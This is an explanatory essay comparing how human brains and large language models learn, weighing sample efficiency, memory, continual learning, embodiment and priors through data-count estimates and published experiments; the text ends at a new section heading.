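# What the differences between human brains and large language models show about how far LLMs can advance

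## The argument from the human brain and how to test it

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. The technique behind them, the artificial neural network, began as brain science. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed treating each brain cell, or neuron, as a switch that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such switches could carry out simple calculations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts that they wanted to describe the nervous system and accidentally laid the foundation of artificial intelligence.

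People now often compare LLMs with the brain and ask what the models lack. Humans learn from much less text, keep memories for decades, learn throughout their lives, have bodies and pursue their own goals. Some engineers see these differences as proof that LLMs could get much better, while some researchers see them as symptoms of a wrong approach. Others think the comparisons are unfair, or that the differences are real but matter little in practice.

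### How an LLM learns

An LLM handles text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. Given a stretch of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that might follow. The program picks one, adds it to the end and runs the network again. The probabilities depend on the network's weights (or parameters), the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

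The weights start out random. Developers then run pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The network guesses the next token of real text trillions of times, and after each batch an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the right tokens more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model acquires any knowledge of grammar or history because it helps with prediction, not because developers write it in.

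After pretraining, a model can continue any document but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a person or a checking program scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes behaviour that scored well more likely. This provides much less information per token than pretraining, in which the model learns from every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that on tasks a machine can check, a model may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before the algorithm receives one bit of information. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from this later training, and from letting models compute for longer on each problem, rather than from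 size alone.

Developers normally don't change a model's weights after releasing it. A conversation changes only what is in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. Models can still learn a surprising amount this way. Engineers call it in-context learning when a model picks up a task from that text while its weights stay the same. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recalls giving an early model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern. The model was in effect fitting a line to the data, though not very well, and it had not been trained on that exact exercise.

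A model normally loses what it learns this way when the session ends. Patel has complained that when he writes an essay with an LLM, its suggestions are bad for the first few paragraphs and become good once it has seen his rewrites, but by the next session it has lost its feel for his style. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this complaint in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* and replies that it is by now a "Skill Issue", meaning that the user could get around it by using the tools better.

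Developers usually keep a model's weights fixed while it is in use, but they can change them. They already update released models with further rounds of training, and they also connect them to databases of recent facts. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could edit its weights itself. The researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its own graded answers. They blocked all ordinary training, so the model had to work out its edits by reasoning. Its best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems it had never seen. This is still far from how a person improves. In five of the first eight sessions the model withdrew its edit, and every session began again from the original weights, so improvements did not accumulate across sessions.

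### How a brain learns

A brain also stores what it learns in the strength of connections, the synapses between neurons, and people usually compare a model's weights to these. But synapses keep changing while the brain is in use. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, lists many time scales of biological learning: seconds for getting used to a noise, hours for adjusting a movement, years for a life's experience, and millennia for evolution. It lists only two for LLMs, a long pretraining and a fast phase of use that leaves the weights unchanged.

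That count is a little harsh, since it leaves out reinforcement learning and gives no credit for in-context learning. Amodei instead places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and learning within a lifetime, because a baby's brain starts with a lot of structure and an LLM starts from random numbers. He places in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. If he is right, no stage of an LLM's life exactly matches a stage of a human life, and any claim that people need less data than LLMs depends on which stages one compares.

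Brains also add new memories without destroying old ones, which Fellous and colleagues attribute to daily consolidation during sleep. Artificial networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when developers train them on new material. Neuroscientists are still working out how the brain avoids this. The Transmitter's *How brains prevent 'catastrophic forgetting'* (2026) describes a simulation in which inhibiting particular dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives signals, let overlapping groups of neurons form without erasing existing memories. Whether real brains use this mechanism is still unknown.

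A brain also sits in a body. It moves muscles, senses what happens and adjusts, and brains and bodies evolved together. Pretraining has nothing like this. The text is fixed in advance, so the model's predictions don't affect what it reads next.

### Five differences

Five differences carry most of the debate.

- Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People become fluent in a language after far less of it than LLMs train on.
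- Persistent memory is information from earlier sessions that remains available later, wherever the system stores it. People have it by default; an LLM has it only if somebody builds it around or into the model.
- Continual learning means improving through experience after release without losing earlier skills. It differs from memory roughly as practising the violin differs from keeping a diary of one's lessons.
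- Embodiment is having a body that senses the physical world and acts on it. Most LLMs meet the world through text and images that other people made.
- Agency is setting and pursuing goals over time, which includes acting in order to find things out. Children do this without instruction, whereas an LLM usually starts from a request.

These five gaps overlap, so one cannot measure them separately and add them up. An infant who keeps dropping a spoon is using a body, pursuing a goal of sorts, and probably learning about gravity faster than it would by watching. If so, part of the human lead in sample efficiency comes from embodiment and agency, and adding all three gaps in full would count that part more than once.

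### A billion tokens

Patel's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, a conversation from February 2025, includes a clear statement of the argument from the brain near the end. Dean was then Google's chief scientist. Shazeer had co-invented the transformer, the network design behind most current LLMs, and both were leading the development of Gemini.

Dean doubted that the standard training objective extracts all it could from each token, and he suggested ways to get more out of the same text. A model in training might do much more work when it reaches "the answer is" than when it reaches "the". Researchers could also hide parts of a text and make the model infer them, as they already do with images. Or they could train on the world's text a hundred times with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training to keep it from simply memorising. Dean admitted that this would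 take a lot of computation, but it was the reason he did not believe that text was running out.

Shazeer then said that "a person has seen a billion tokens", and Dean added that people are pretty good at a lot of things. LLMs train on trillions of tokens.

Patel saw that the remark could support two opposite conclusions. One is that LLMs still have a very long way to go, since just matching humans would mean an improvement of several orders of magnitude. The other is that such a large gap is a sign that LLMs are doing something different in kind. He called it a "modus ponens, modus tollens thing", after the two ways of reasoning from an if-then statement. Suppose that if LLMs learn in basically the way people do, then they can become as sample-efficient as people. Someone who is confident that LLMs do learn that way will expect the improvement, while someone who agrees on the numbers but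 doubts that LLMs can close so large a gap will conclude that they learn differently.

Asked what it would take to close the gap, Dean proposed three changes without choosing between the readings. He would change the training objective, because predicting the next token is only loosely related to how people learn. A person might read a whole chapter and then try the questions at the back. He would also train on far more visual data. Above all, he would let models act and observe the results, as infants do when they pick things up and drop them. Shazeer added that some learning needs no new data. Physicists have learned from thought experiments, and a chess program gets good by playing against itself, given only the rules.

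This answer is hopeful, but it blurs Patel's distinction. A system with a new objective, trained on video and learning by its own actions, would differ from the LLMs of 2025 in most of the ways that critics of LLMs ask for. Whether to call it an improved LLM or a replacement is partly a matter of taste, but how much of the existing work (the trained weights, the data and the methods) would carry over is a factual question.

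### The argument in premises

Let X be some ability, such as becoming fluent in a language from a billion tokens. The optimistic reading then runs as follows.

1. People do X with limited means.
2. Today's LLMs do not do X, or need vastly greater means to do it.
3. A brain is a physical system, and nothing known forbids a machine from doing what a brain does.
4. So a machine that does X is possible.
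5. So LLMs have headroom, that is, room for improvement beyond today's models.

Steps 1 to 4 are fairly well supported, though people contest the first two for particular abilities. For instance, human means may be less limited than they seem if evolution has already done part of the learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, discussed this with Patel in November 2025. He granted that evolution may explain why people see and move so well, but thought it a poor explanation for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concluded that people may simply have better machine learning, and he regards the way they learn as "a proof that it can be done".

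It does prove that something can be done. The trouble is in the move from 4 to 5. Write $D(m)$ for the amount of data that a machine $m$ needs to reach some fixed level of skill, let $M$ be the set of all machines that are physically possible, and let $L$ be the smaller set that engineers could reach by modifying LLMs. The human example, together with the third premise, gives

$$\min_{m \in M} D(m) \le D_{\text{human}}.$$

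A claim that LLMs can match people is a claim about the minimum over $L$. Since $L$ lies inside $M$, its minimum can be no smaller, and it may be a great deal larger. The human figure therefore puts no limit on how much data the best possible LLM would need. To get from 4 to 5 one needs a further premise, that some series of changes leads from today's LLMs to a machine that does X, and no fact about humans can supply it. (The reverse also holds: LLMs may have plenty of headroom in areas where people have no lead at all.)

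People who agree about the human example disagree about this missing premise. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, estimates in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Patel has moved towards the second reading. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), he argues from a calculation about model size that humans are on "a different scaling curve altogether". Sutskever believes that some principle of machine learning accounts for the human advantage, but he declined to describe it, so outsiders cannot tell how different from an LLM a system based on it would be.

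Even if the human brain shows that a machine could learn like a person, it also doesn't show when such a machine will be built or how much it will cost. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion is possible, but that hasn't helped anyone predict when the first commercial fusion plant will open. Sutskever raised a version of the cost problem against his own position, saying that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think. If so, a machine could still learn like a person, but it might need much more hardware than a simple count of synapses suggests.

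The opposite error is to treat the human way of doing X as the only way. Fellous and colleagues describe humans and animals as "proofs by existence" that embodiment may play a crucial role in general intelligence, and they hypothesise that it is necessary. But an existence proof shows only that one route works. Every known generally intelligent creature has a body, but they all have a metabolism too, and sharing a trait doesn't show that general intelligence requires it.

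### Four questions for each difference

Whether the general argument holds depends on which ability replaces X. Four questions make it possible to test the argument one difference at a time.

1. Is the gap real when one measures it on like terms? A count of words leaves out everything a child sees and touches. A comparison of one person with one model sets a specialist against something that has read about every trade. For memory, it matters whether one tests a bare model or a product with notes and search attached, which is what Patel and Mowshowitz were really disagreeing about.

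2. What causes it? Rival explanations make different predictions. If the brain's advantage is its size, larger models should need less data. If it is knowledge that evolution built in, then pretraining ought to make up for it, and a trained model should learn its next skill about as quickly as an educated adult does. Patel thinks this last prediction fails, because even pretrained models need large numbers of expert examples for each new kind of office work.

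3. Has engineering narrowed it? This is the only direct evidence for the missing premise. Successes and failures weigh differently here. One method that works shows that a route exists, while a method that fails rules out only itself. One also has to ask how much of the original LLM survived the change, and whether the gain held up outside the laboratory's own test.

4. What would closing it add? Amodei calls the difference in sample efficiency a genuine puzzle and guesses that it probably doesn't matter, since trained models already adapt well within a long context window. Patel gives an economic reason for thinking that it might not. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would be a hopeless trainee, but a company can train a model that way once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. He expects the gap to matter more in jobs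 that keep throwing up problems unlike anything in the training data. For those, as he describes it, the AI companies plan to automate AI research first and leave sample efficiency to the automated researchers. If that works, human-like learning will arrive as a result of rapid progress, and will not have been a condition for it.

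## Counting how much data people and models learn from

Estimates of how much more data an LLM needs than a person range from a few times as much to about a million times as much, mostly because researchers count different things.

### Words

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour on average. Over 18 years of 16-hour days that makes about 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million. He puts the training sets of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Taking 10 trillion and 200 trillion as the ends of that range gives

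$$\frac{10^{13}}{2\times 10^{8}} = 50{,}000 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2\times 10^{14}}{2\times 10^{8}} = 1{,}000{,}000.$$

Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold, which is true only near the top of his range. He also treats words and tokens as the same thing. Tokens are shorter, so every ratio should be a quarter lower, but this correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the training sets.

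The companies with the strongest models mostly keep the size of their training sets secret, but developers of open models have reported about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2024 or 2025. Figures in the hundreds of trillions are outsiders' estimates.

The amount of language people learn from is better known than the amount models learn from. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, uses a million words a month as a soft upper limit on the speech around a child. That gives 60 million words by age five and about 200 million by age 20. Someone who also reads two or three books a week might reach 400 million by 20. Children who grow up around little talk may hear only 100,000 words a month, or about 30 million by 20.

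Those are extrapolations from samples, but researchers at Princeton have since come close to a full count. For *The Richness of Experience* (2026), Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues put cameras and microphones in fifteen American homes and recorded 12 to 14 hours a day for most of each child's first 1,000 days. The eight homes they have analysed so far each produced 6 to 27 million words. One child, whom they call Coral, heard roughly 10 million words a year. At that rate Coral would hear 180 million by age 18, so Patel's figure looks about right.

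Shazeer's "billion tokens" is harder to reach. To hear a billion words by 18, a child would need someone talking at ordinary conversational speed during every waking hour. Frank's keen reader would reach a billion words in middle age.

The table converts two training-set sizes into words and divides each by each of these human figures. It includes the 100-million-word upper limit of the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text. The organisers chose that limit as roughly the number of words a child has encountered by age 13.

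| Whose words | Words | Times more in 15 trillion tokens | Times more in 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, age 20, little talk at home | 30 million | 380,000 | 2.5 million |
| BabyLM, age 13 | 100 million | 110,000 | 750,000 |
| Patel, adult | 200 million | 56,000 | 380,000 |
| Frank, age 20, keen reader | 400 million | 28,000 | 190,000 |
| Shazeer, "a person" | 1 billion | 11,000 | 75,000 |

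So even by the most generous count of human data, LLMs learn from about ten thousand times as much. In 2023 Frank put the gap between LLMs and children at four or five orders of magnitude, based on models trained on 0.5 to 3.6 trillion tokens. Training sets have since grown roughly tenfold while the amount of language children hear has not, so the ratio has risen by the same factor without LLMs becoming any worse at learning. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* estimates that a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At Patel's pace, a person would hear about a trillion words in that time. Hearing DeepSeek-V3's training set would take closer to a million years.

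### Repetitions

All these figures count each word once, when it arrives. A learner may go over it many times afterwards, and Raviv and colleagues found that this repetition made a great difference to a network trained on one child's speech.

Their network starts with random weights and works on sound. One part learns to sort speech into units 20 milliseconds long, and another learns to predict the next unit. The researchers fed it the speech from Coral's days in order. At the end of each day, it also replayed speech from earlier days, mostly recent ones, to imitate what brains seem to do during sleep. With a single pass over each day's speech, it learned hardly any words. It needed 25 to 30 passes to keep up with Coral, and more replay than that added little. Counting every repeat, the network therefore processed 250 to 300 million words for each year's 10 million.

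With that much replay, the networks followed the vocabulary growth of all eight children, with an average timing error of 22 days. This is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the researchers fitted the amount of replay and two other settings separately for each child, which produced some of the agreement. They also replaced the noisy recordings with clean synthetic speech. Parents reported which words their child understood, whereas a word counted as learned by the network once it had confidently predicted the word's sounds at least 15 times, and the network had no way to learn what any word meant.

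The most telling result for sample efficiency came from training the network on less speech. With 30% of Coral's daily speech input, it learned 80 of the 649 words on a standard checklist by 24 months. With 10%, it learned none. That 10% is about 80,000 words a month, close to Frank's estimate for children in the quietest homes, and those children do learn to talk. They clearly learn more than the network from nearly the same amount of speech, though they also see who is speaking and what about.

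### Practice

For skills other than language, people usually count practice. A common example is AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build and command armies in real time. DeepMind (2019) reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players.

AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 games between people. At about ten minutes a game, that is some 18 years of play. Then twelve learning programs played against one another and their own past versions for 44 days. Each took in about 25,000 new game steps a second, and a step covered about 0.37 seconds of game time, so the total comes to

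$$12 \times 25{,}000 \times 0.369 \times 44 \times 86{,}400 \approx 4.2\times 10^{11}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 13,300 years. Someone who plays four hours a day for ten years accumulates 1.7 years of play. The ratio is nearly 8,000.

But it isn't clear that all twelve learners should be added together. Only three were meant to become good all-round players, one for each of the game's races. The other nine looked for weaknesses to exploit. Counting a single learner, with about 1,100 years of play, lowers the ratio to roughly 660. For the first version of AlphaStar, bit-tech quotes DeepMind's figure of up to 200 years per agent. However, counting one agent alone somewhat understates the experience it learned from, because it also benefits from playing opponents that have trained for centuries.

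Much of the system's skill came from imitating people. In an earlier announcement, DeepMind (2019) wrote that after copying human games, and before any self-play, the first version beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games. That opponent plays at around the gold level of the human rankings, a respectable amateur standard.

Whichever total one picks, the comparison is between an educated person and an untrained network. People who take up StarCraft already know what a map is, why a wall might help and that soldiers can die. AlphaStar's networks began with random weights and had to learn all of this from the game. The example is good evidence of how DeepMind trained game-playing programs in 2019, but weak evidence of how quickly a pretrained LLM could learn something new.

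Reinforcement learning on LLMs is a closer case, because the model has been through pretraining. Patel points out that a student tries a textbook problem once or twice, while a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each. He has in mind GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method that compares a model's attempts at one problem with each other. If attempt $i$ receives the score $r_i$, the algorithm computes

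$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of the group and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. It makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If all the attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

This explains why the numbers get so large. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ has a chance of $1-(1-p)^n$ of solving it at least once in $n$ attempts. If $p$ is one in a thousand, the model needs about 700 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Much of the practice is a search for a correct answer to learn from. A student who gets stuck can instead look up the worked solution or ask a teacher what went wrong.

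The model needs hundreds of times as many attempts as the student, but both have used only one problem. The model generates its own attempts, so it has to be given only the question and a way to check the answer. Problems are therefore the right unit for judging whether data will run out. The gap in attempts still shows that the model uses its experience much less efficiently than the student does.

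### The same lesson for people and models

Teaching people and pretrained models the same new material gives a cleaner comparison. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025), Han and McClelland taught both a made-up ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill: Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy. The names are familiar to both people and LLMs, but neither has any facts about who would win.

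During training, the learners saw only neighbours in the ranking. For each of the four neighbouring pairs, they judged two sentences true or false, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein" and "Lincoln is worse than Einstein", and then saw the right answer. Each pair's names always appeared in the same order. The 72 people, recruited online, went through these eight sentences 20 times, with some arithmetic in between. The test then covered every pair in both orders, without feedback. Doing well on it required reversing the learned facts (if Lincoln is better than Einstein, Einstein is worse than Lincoln) and chaining them together across the ranking.

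Han and McClelland used two methods to teach the same course to three open models: DeepSeek 67B Chat, Llama 3 70B Instruct and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. One was fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples. This changed a small set of extra weights attached to the model. The other was in-context learning, in which the earlier sentences and answers accumulated in the context window.

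| | Repetitions to pass 90% | Score on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 2 | above fine-tuning, below people |
| People | 10 | 86–90% |
| Fine-tuning | 35 | 73–79% |

The lower score in each range comes from rankings that put Presley above Einstein, contrary to what most people would guess. The difference between the two kinds of ranking was statistically reliable for the fine-tuned models but not for people. Models learning in context also had trouble with the unexpected rankings when they had to chain facts.

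People therefore learned 3.5 times faster than models did through fine-tuning and five times slower than models did through in-context learning. These ratios are strikingly small compared with those above. They are also somewhat uncertain. Fine-tuning speed depends on settings such as the learning rate, and the researchers tried only a few combinations. They also excluded the 18 people who had not learned the sentences well enough by the end, so the human scores describe only successful learners. Every model run passed the same threshold.

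The difference in how well people and models could use what they had learned is harder to explain away. The fine-tuned models answered the original sentences perfectly but did no better than chance on the reversed ones. They understood less than people did, despite remembering more. Many of the people had combined the separate sentences into one ranked list without being told to. Of the 54 people kept in the analysis, 37 reported relying on such a list during the test. Those 37 scored about 10 percentage points higher than the others and answered faster.

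When Han and McClelland gave Llama 3.1 the finished ranking in a single line, it answered almost perfectly. So the model could use a good summary but had not made one, even when the prompt told it to reason before answering. I am not confident that this still holds, because none of the three models had the long reinforcement training in step-by-step reasoning that later models get, and such training might encourage a model to write down a ranking.

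Newer experiments have only partly tested this. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people and models chose for themselves what to practise before a test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during practice, but their performance dropped significantly on the test. This resembles the fine-tuned models' trouble with the chess ranking. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on test items like those it had practised and close to the human level on unfamiliar ones, so the weakness doesn't seem to be inherent to LLMs.

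People did better than models in a smaller experiment. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025) had eight students play 20 rounds of Twenty Questions, a game of finding a hidden answer through yes-or-no questions. All eight finished with a higher total than Claude, the best of the models. The paper concludes that people learn faster from experience. But a player who was better from the first round could also finish with a higher total without learning faster, and eight students is a small sample.

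Two other works compare how people and models learn rather than how fast, and the two can learn in similar ways while needing very different amounts of data. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found that an LLM tuned on human answers could reproduce the peaks and troughs of people's average learning curves on logical rules, but a model tuned on the correct answers fitted people less well. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026), a review, reports that people and LLMs both relied mainly on context when their examples were diverse.

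### The choice of yardstick

A ratio between LLMs and people means something only once one has named the skill that both are to reach. For a skill level $s$, the quantity of interest is

$$R(s) = \frac{D_{\text{LLM}}(s)}{D_{\text{person}}(s)},$$

where each $D$ is the smallest amount of data that gets the learner to $s$. The word count puts something else on top: all the text that a developer chose to use. That text also paid for law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, which no single adult has mastered. Some of it may have added very little. A frontier training set is therefore only an upper bound on what an LLM would need to match one person.

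Next-word prediction is a poor measure for this comparison because people don't need to be good at predicting the exact next word of a web page, though it is the obvious choice for engineers because pretraining optimises it. LLMs were already better at it than people in 2022, and no lifetime of reading would bring a person up to their level. At that level, $D_{\text{person}}$ is infinite and $R$ is zero, which would wrongly suggest that people learn far less efficiently than LLMs.

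Even within language, the answer depends on the test. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained small models on transcripts of what children in 20 English-speaking families heard. In one test, the models had to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, so guessing would score 50%. A version of GPT-2, an early LLM, averaged 55% when trained on a single family's transcripts and 67% when trained on all 20. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, it stayed at 50% either way. Models seem to start learning grammar from very little text, but not knowledge of the world. However, all 20 families together supplied only 2.8 million tokens, about what Coral heard in three or four months, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn from a whole childhood of speech.

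Frank warned in 2023 that researchers often test LLMs and children differently, giving LLMs complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with a lot of help. He still expected a gap after fairer testing, because adults pass most of the tests set for LLMs despite having seen far less text. He added that models trained on human amounts of language produced incoherent autocompletion at best and could not learn in context. This is the best reason to think that $R$ is large for general reasoning, and that surplus knowledge of law and programming doesn't account for the whole difference. The size of $R$ depends on the smallest training set that would give an LLM the general competence of an ordinary adult. Developers have had little reason to look for that minimum while more text was easy to get.

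## Testing whether prior knowledge explains the gap

A learner's prior is what it knows or assumes before it starts a task. People who take up StarCraft have far better priors than AlphaStar's untrained networks had. If that is the main reason people learn quickly, we can infer little about how well LLMs learn from comparing people with untrained networks, and a pretrained LLM should learn a new skill about as fast as an educated adult.

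### Games without familiar cues

Researchers can measure how much a prior helps by changing a task so that the prior no longer fits. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, using a small platform game. The player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and takes it to a door. The researchers made versions that looked or handled differently but had the same structure and shortest route. A new group of 120 people played each version. They knew which keyboard keys to use and that they should finish quickly, but not what the goal was.

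| What the researchers changed | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for monsters and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
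| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues masked together | 20 | 40 |

Knowing about particular objects helped. Nearly everyone who could see the key and the door went to the key first, but only 42 of 120 people did when both were shown as plain blocks. General assumptions helped more, especially that a distinct object is worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike.

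For comparison, Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learning program driven by curiosity. The full game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one, which took it about 4 million inputs. Masking the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces made no significant difference. Removing visual similarity nearly doubled the time it took. They attributed this to the program's convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across an image, so even this "blank" program had one useful assumption built in.

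Masking the cues slowed people elevenfold, but their lead over the program is much larger than that. On the small game, people needed about 3,000 inputs, roughly 1,300 times fewer than the program, and made them in just under a minute. At that rate, 20 minutes on the fully masked game comes to some 60,000 inputs, still about 65 times fewer than the program used on the small game, which was easier. Very roughly, then, masking the cues cut people's thousandfold lead by a factor of ten.

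That probably understates the value of prior knowledge, because the players still knew about gravity and arrow keys, and that games have goals. Many also gave up on the fully masked version, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, they struggled to finish the game themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

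Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, players assumed they had to reach a princess and went straight to her, missing rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the players did.

### A program with human-like assumptions

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, worked in the other direction and gave human-like assumptions to a program. Their program, EMPA, assumes from the start that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that some of them move or chase others, that things happen when objects touch, and that the game ends when the number of some kind of object reaches zero. It has to learn which rules of this type apply in the game at hand. It scores each possible set of rules $\theta$ by Bayes' rule,

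$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\,p(\theta),$$

where $s$ is the series of game states so far and $a$ the actions that EMPA took. Rules that predicted what happened gain probability. The prior, $p(\theta)$, is the same for every set of rules that EMPA's language can express. The strong assumption lies in the language itself, because any rule that it cannot express has no chance at all.

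Even with ten kinds of object, there are more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible sets of rules. But identifying one of them takes only $\log_2(3.6\times 10^{37}) \approx 125$ bits, about as much information as sixteen characters of plain text, and a few hundred well-chosen moves can supply that much.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, all drawn as plain coloured blocks. They measured efficiency as the share of levels completed, multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games, and it did better than them on about two-thirds of the 90. DDQN, a deep reinforcement-learning program without EMPA's assumptions, was less than a hundredth as efficient as people on 67 games, and less than a ten-thousandth as efficient on 22.

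Knowing what kinds of rules to expect wasn't enough on its own. When the researchers made EMPA explore at random, it failed at many of the games, and removing parts of its planning hurt its performance about as much. EMPA was fast partly because it went straight to objects it hadn't touched yet and simulated moves before making them.

EMPA also has help that people don't get. It receives a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and its rule language is a subset of the one in which the games were written. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work where its assumptions fit less well. Their result shows that the right assumptions, used well, are enough to learn simple games as fast as people do, but it doesn't show where people get their assumptions.

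### What evolution could have stored

Some human priors come from evolution and others from growing up. Dubey and colleagues note that the priors their players relied on most also appear earliest in life. Infants have a primitive notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but don't recognise individual objects quickly until 18 to 24 months. An ability that appears early isn't necessarily inborn, though, because even a two-month-old has had two months of experience.

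Experience from childhood can help explain why a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. But even counting all 16 years of life as training, Patel estimates that the teenager needs at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their cars. Those years contain about 93,000 waking hours, so for his estimate to hold, the companies must have needed at least 93 million hours. He gives no figure for their data, and the amount a fleet of cars has recorded is only an upper limit on what a driving system needs.

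A person hears and reads an estimated 200 million words from birth to 18, while an LLM trains on trillions of tokens. Childhood learning can't explain this gap, because the estimate already includes childhood. For prior training to make up the difference, it would have to be inborn.

The size of the genome limits how much that could be. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) gives it as about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities and so holds two bits:

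$$3.2\times10^{9}\times 2\ \text{bits} = 6.4\times10^{9}\ \text{bits} = 0.8\ \text{gigabytes}.$$

Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes is roughly the size of the genome if each letter takes up a whole byte. Frontier models take up terabytes, he points out, and a single terabyte is 1,250 times the size of the genome. Even a small LLM is larger than the genome. The version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights needs about 12 gigabytes, according to *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on Wellesley College's website. The genome also has to specify the rest of the body, and any knowledge of language in it would have to suit every language, because genes don't vary with the language people speak.

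The genome can't hold a list of the brain's connections either. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that listing the connections of the human cortex alone would take at least $10^{15}$ bits, five to six orders of magnitude more than the genome contains.

These comparisons would matter less if the genome held knowledge in a very compressed form. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes evolution as lossy compression of what an animal's ancestors experienced. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning, and that animals are born with structured wiring that lets them learn very rapidly.

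Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested how far such compression can go. They trained a small "genomic" network to output the strength of the connection between any two neurons in a larger network, given the neurons' labels. They built the larger network from these outputs, trained it briefly on its task, fitted the small network to the improved weights, and repeated the cycle. About 2,000 numbers were enough to generate a network of 600,000 weights that classified 94% of handwritten digits correctly before any further training, compared with 98% for an ordinarily trained network. When they increased the compression to 1,038-fold, accuracy before further training fell to 79%. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that compressed networks could match directly trained ones on two other tasks.

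So a small genome can encode a surprising amount of skill. But a one-terabyte model compressed 1,038-fold would still be nearly a gigabyte, more than the whole genome, and language is a much more complex skill than reading digits.

The compressed start also did little to speed up learning. On a set of small colour photographs, the networks that Shuvaev and colleagues generated began with a higher score but then improved along the same curve as networks with random weights. Starting weights inherited from training on handwritten digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. Inheriting only the early layers did help networks move from the colour photographs to pictures of house numbers. Zador claims that inborn wiring helps animals learn quickly, but in these experiments it mostly improved the networks' initial performance, not their learning speed.

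### Inborn training signals

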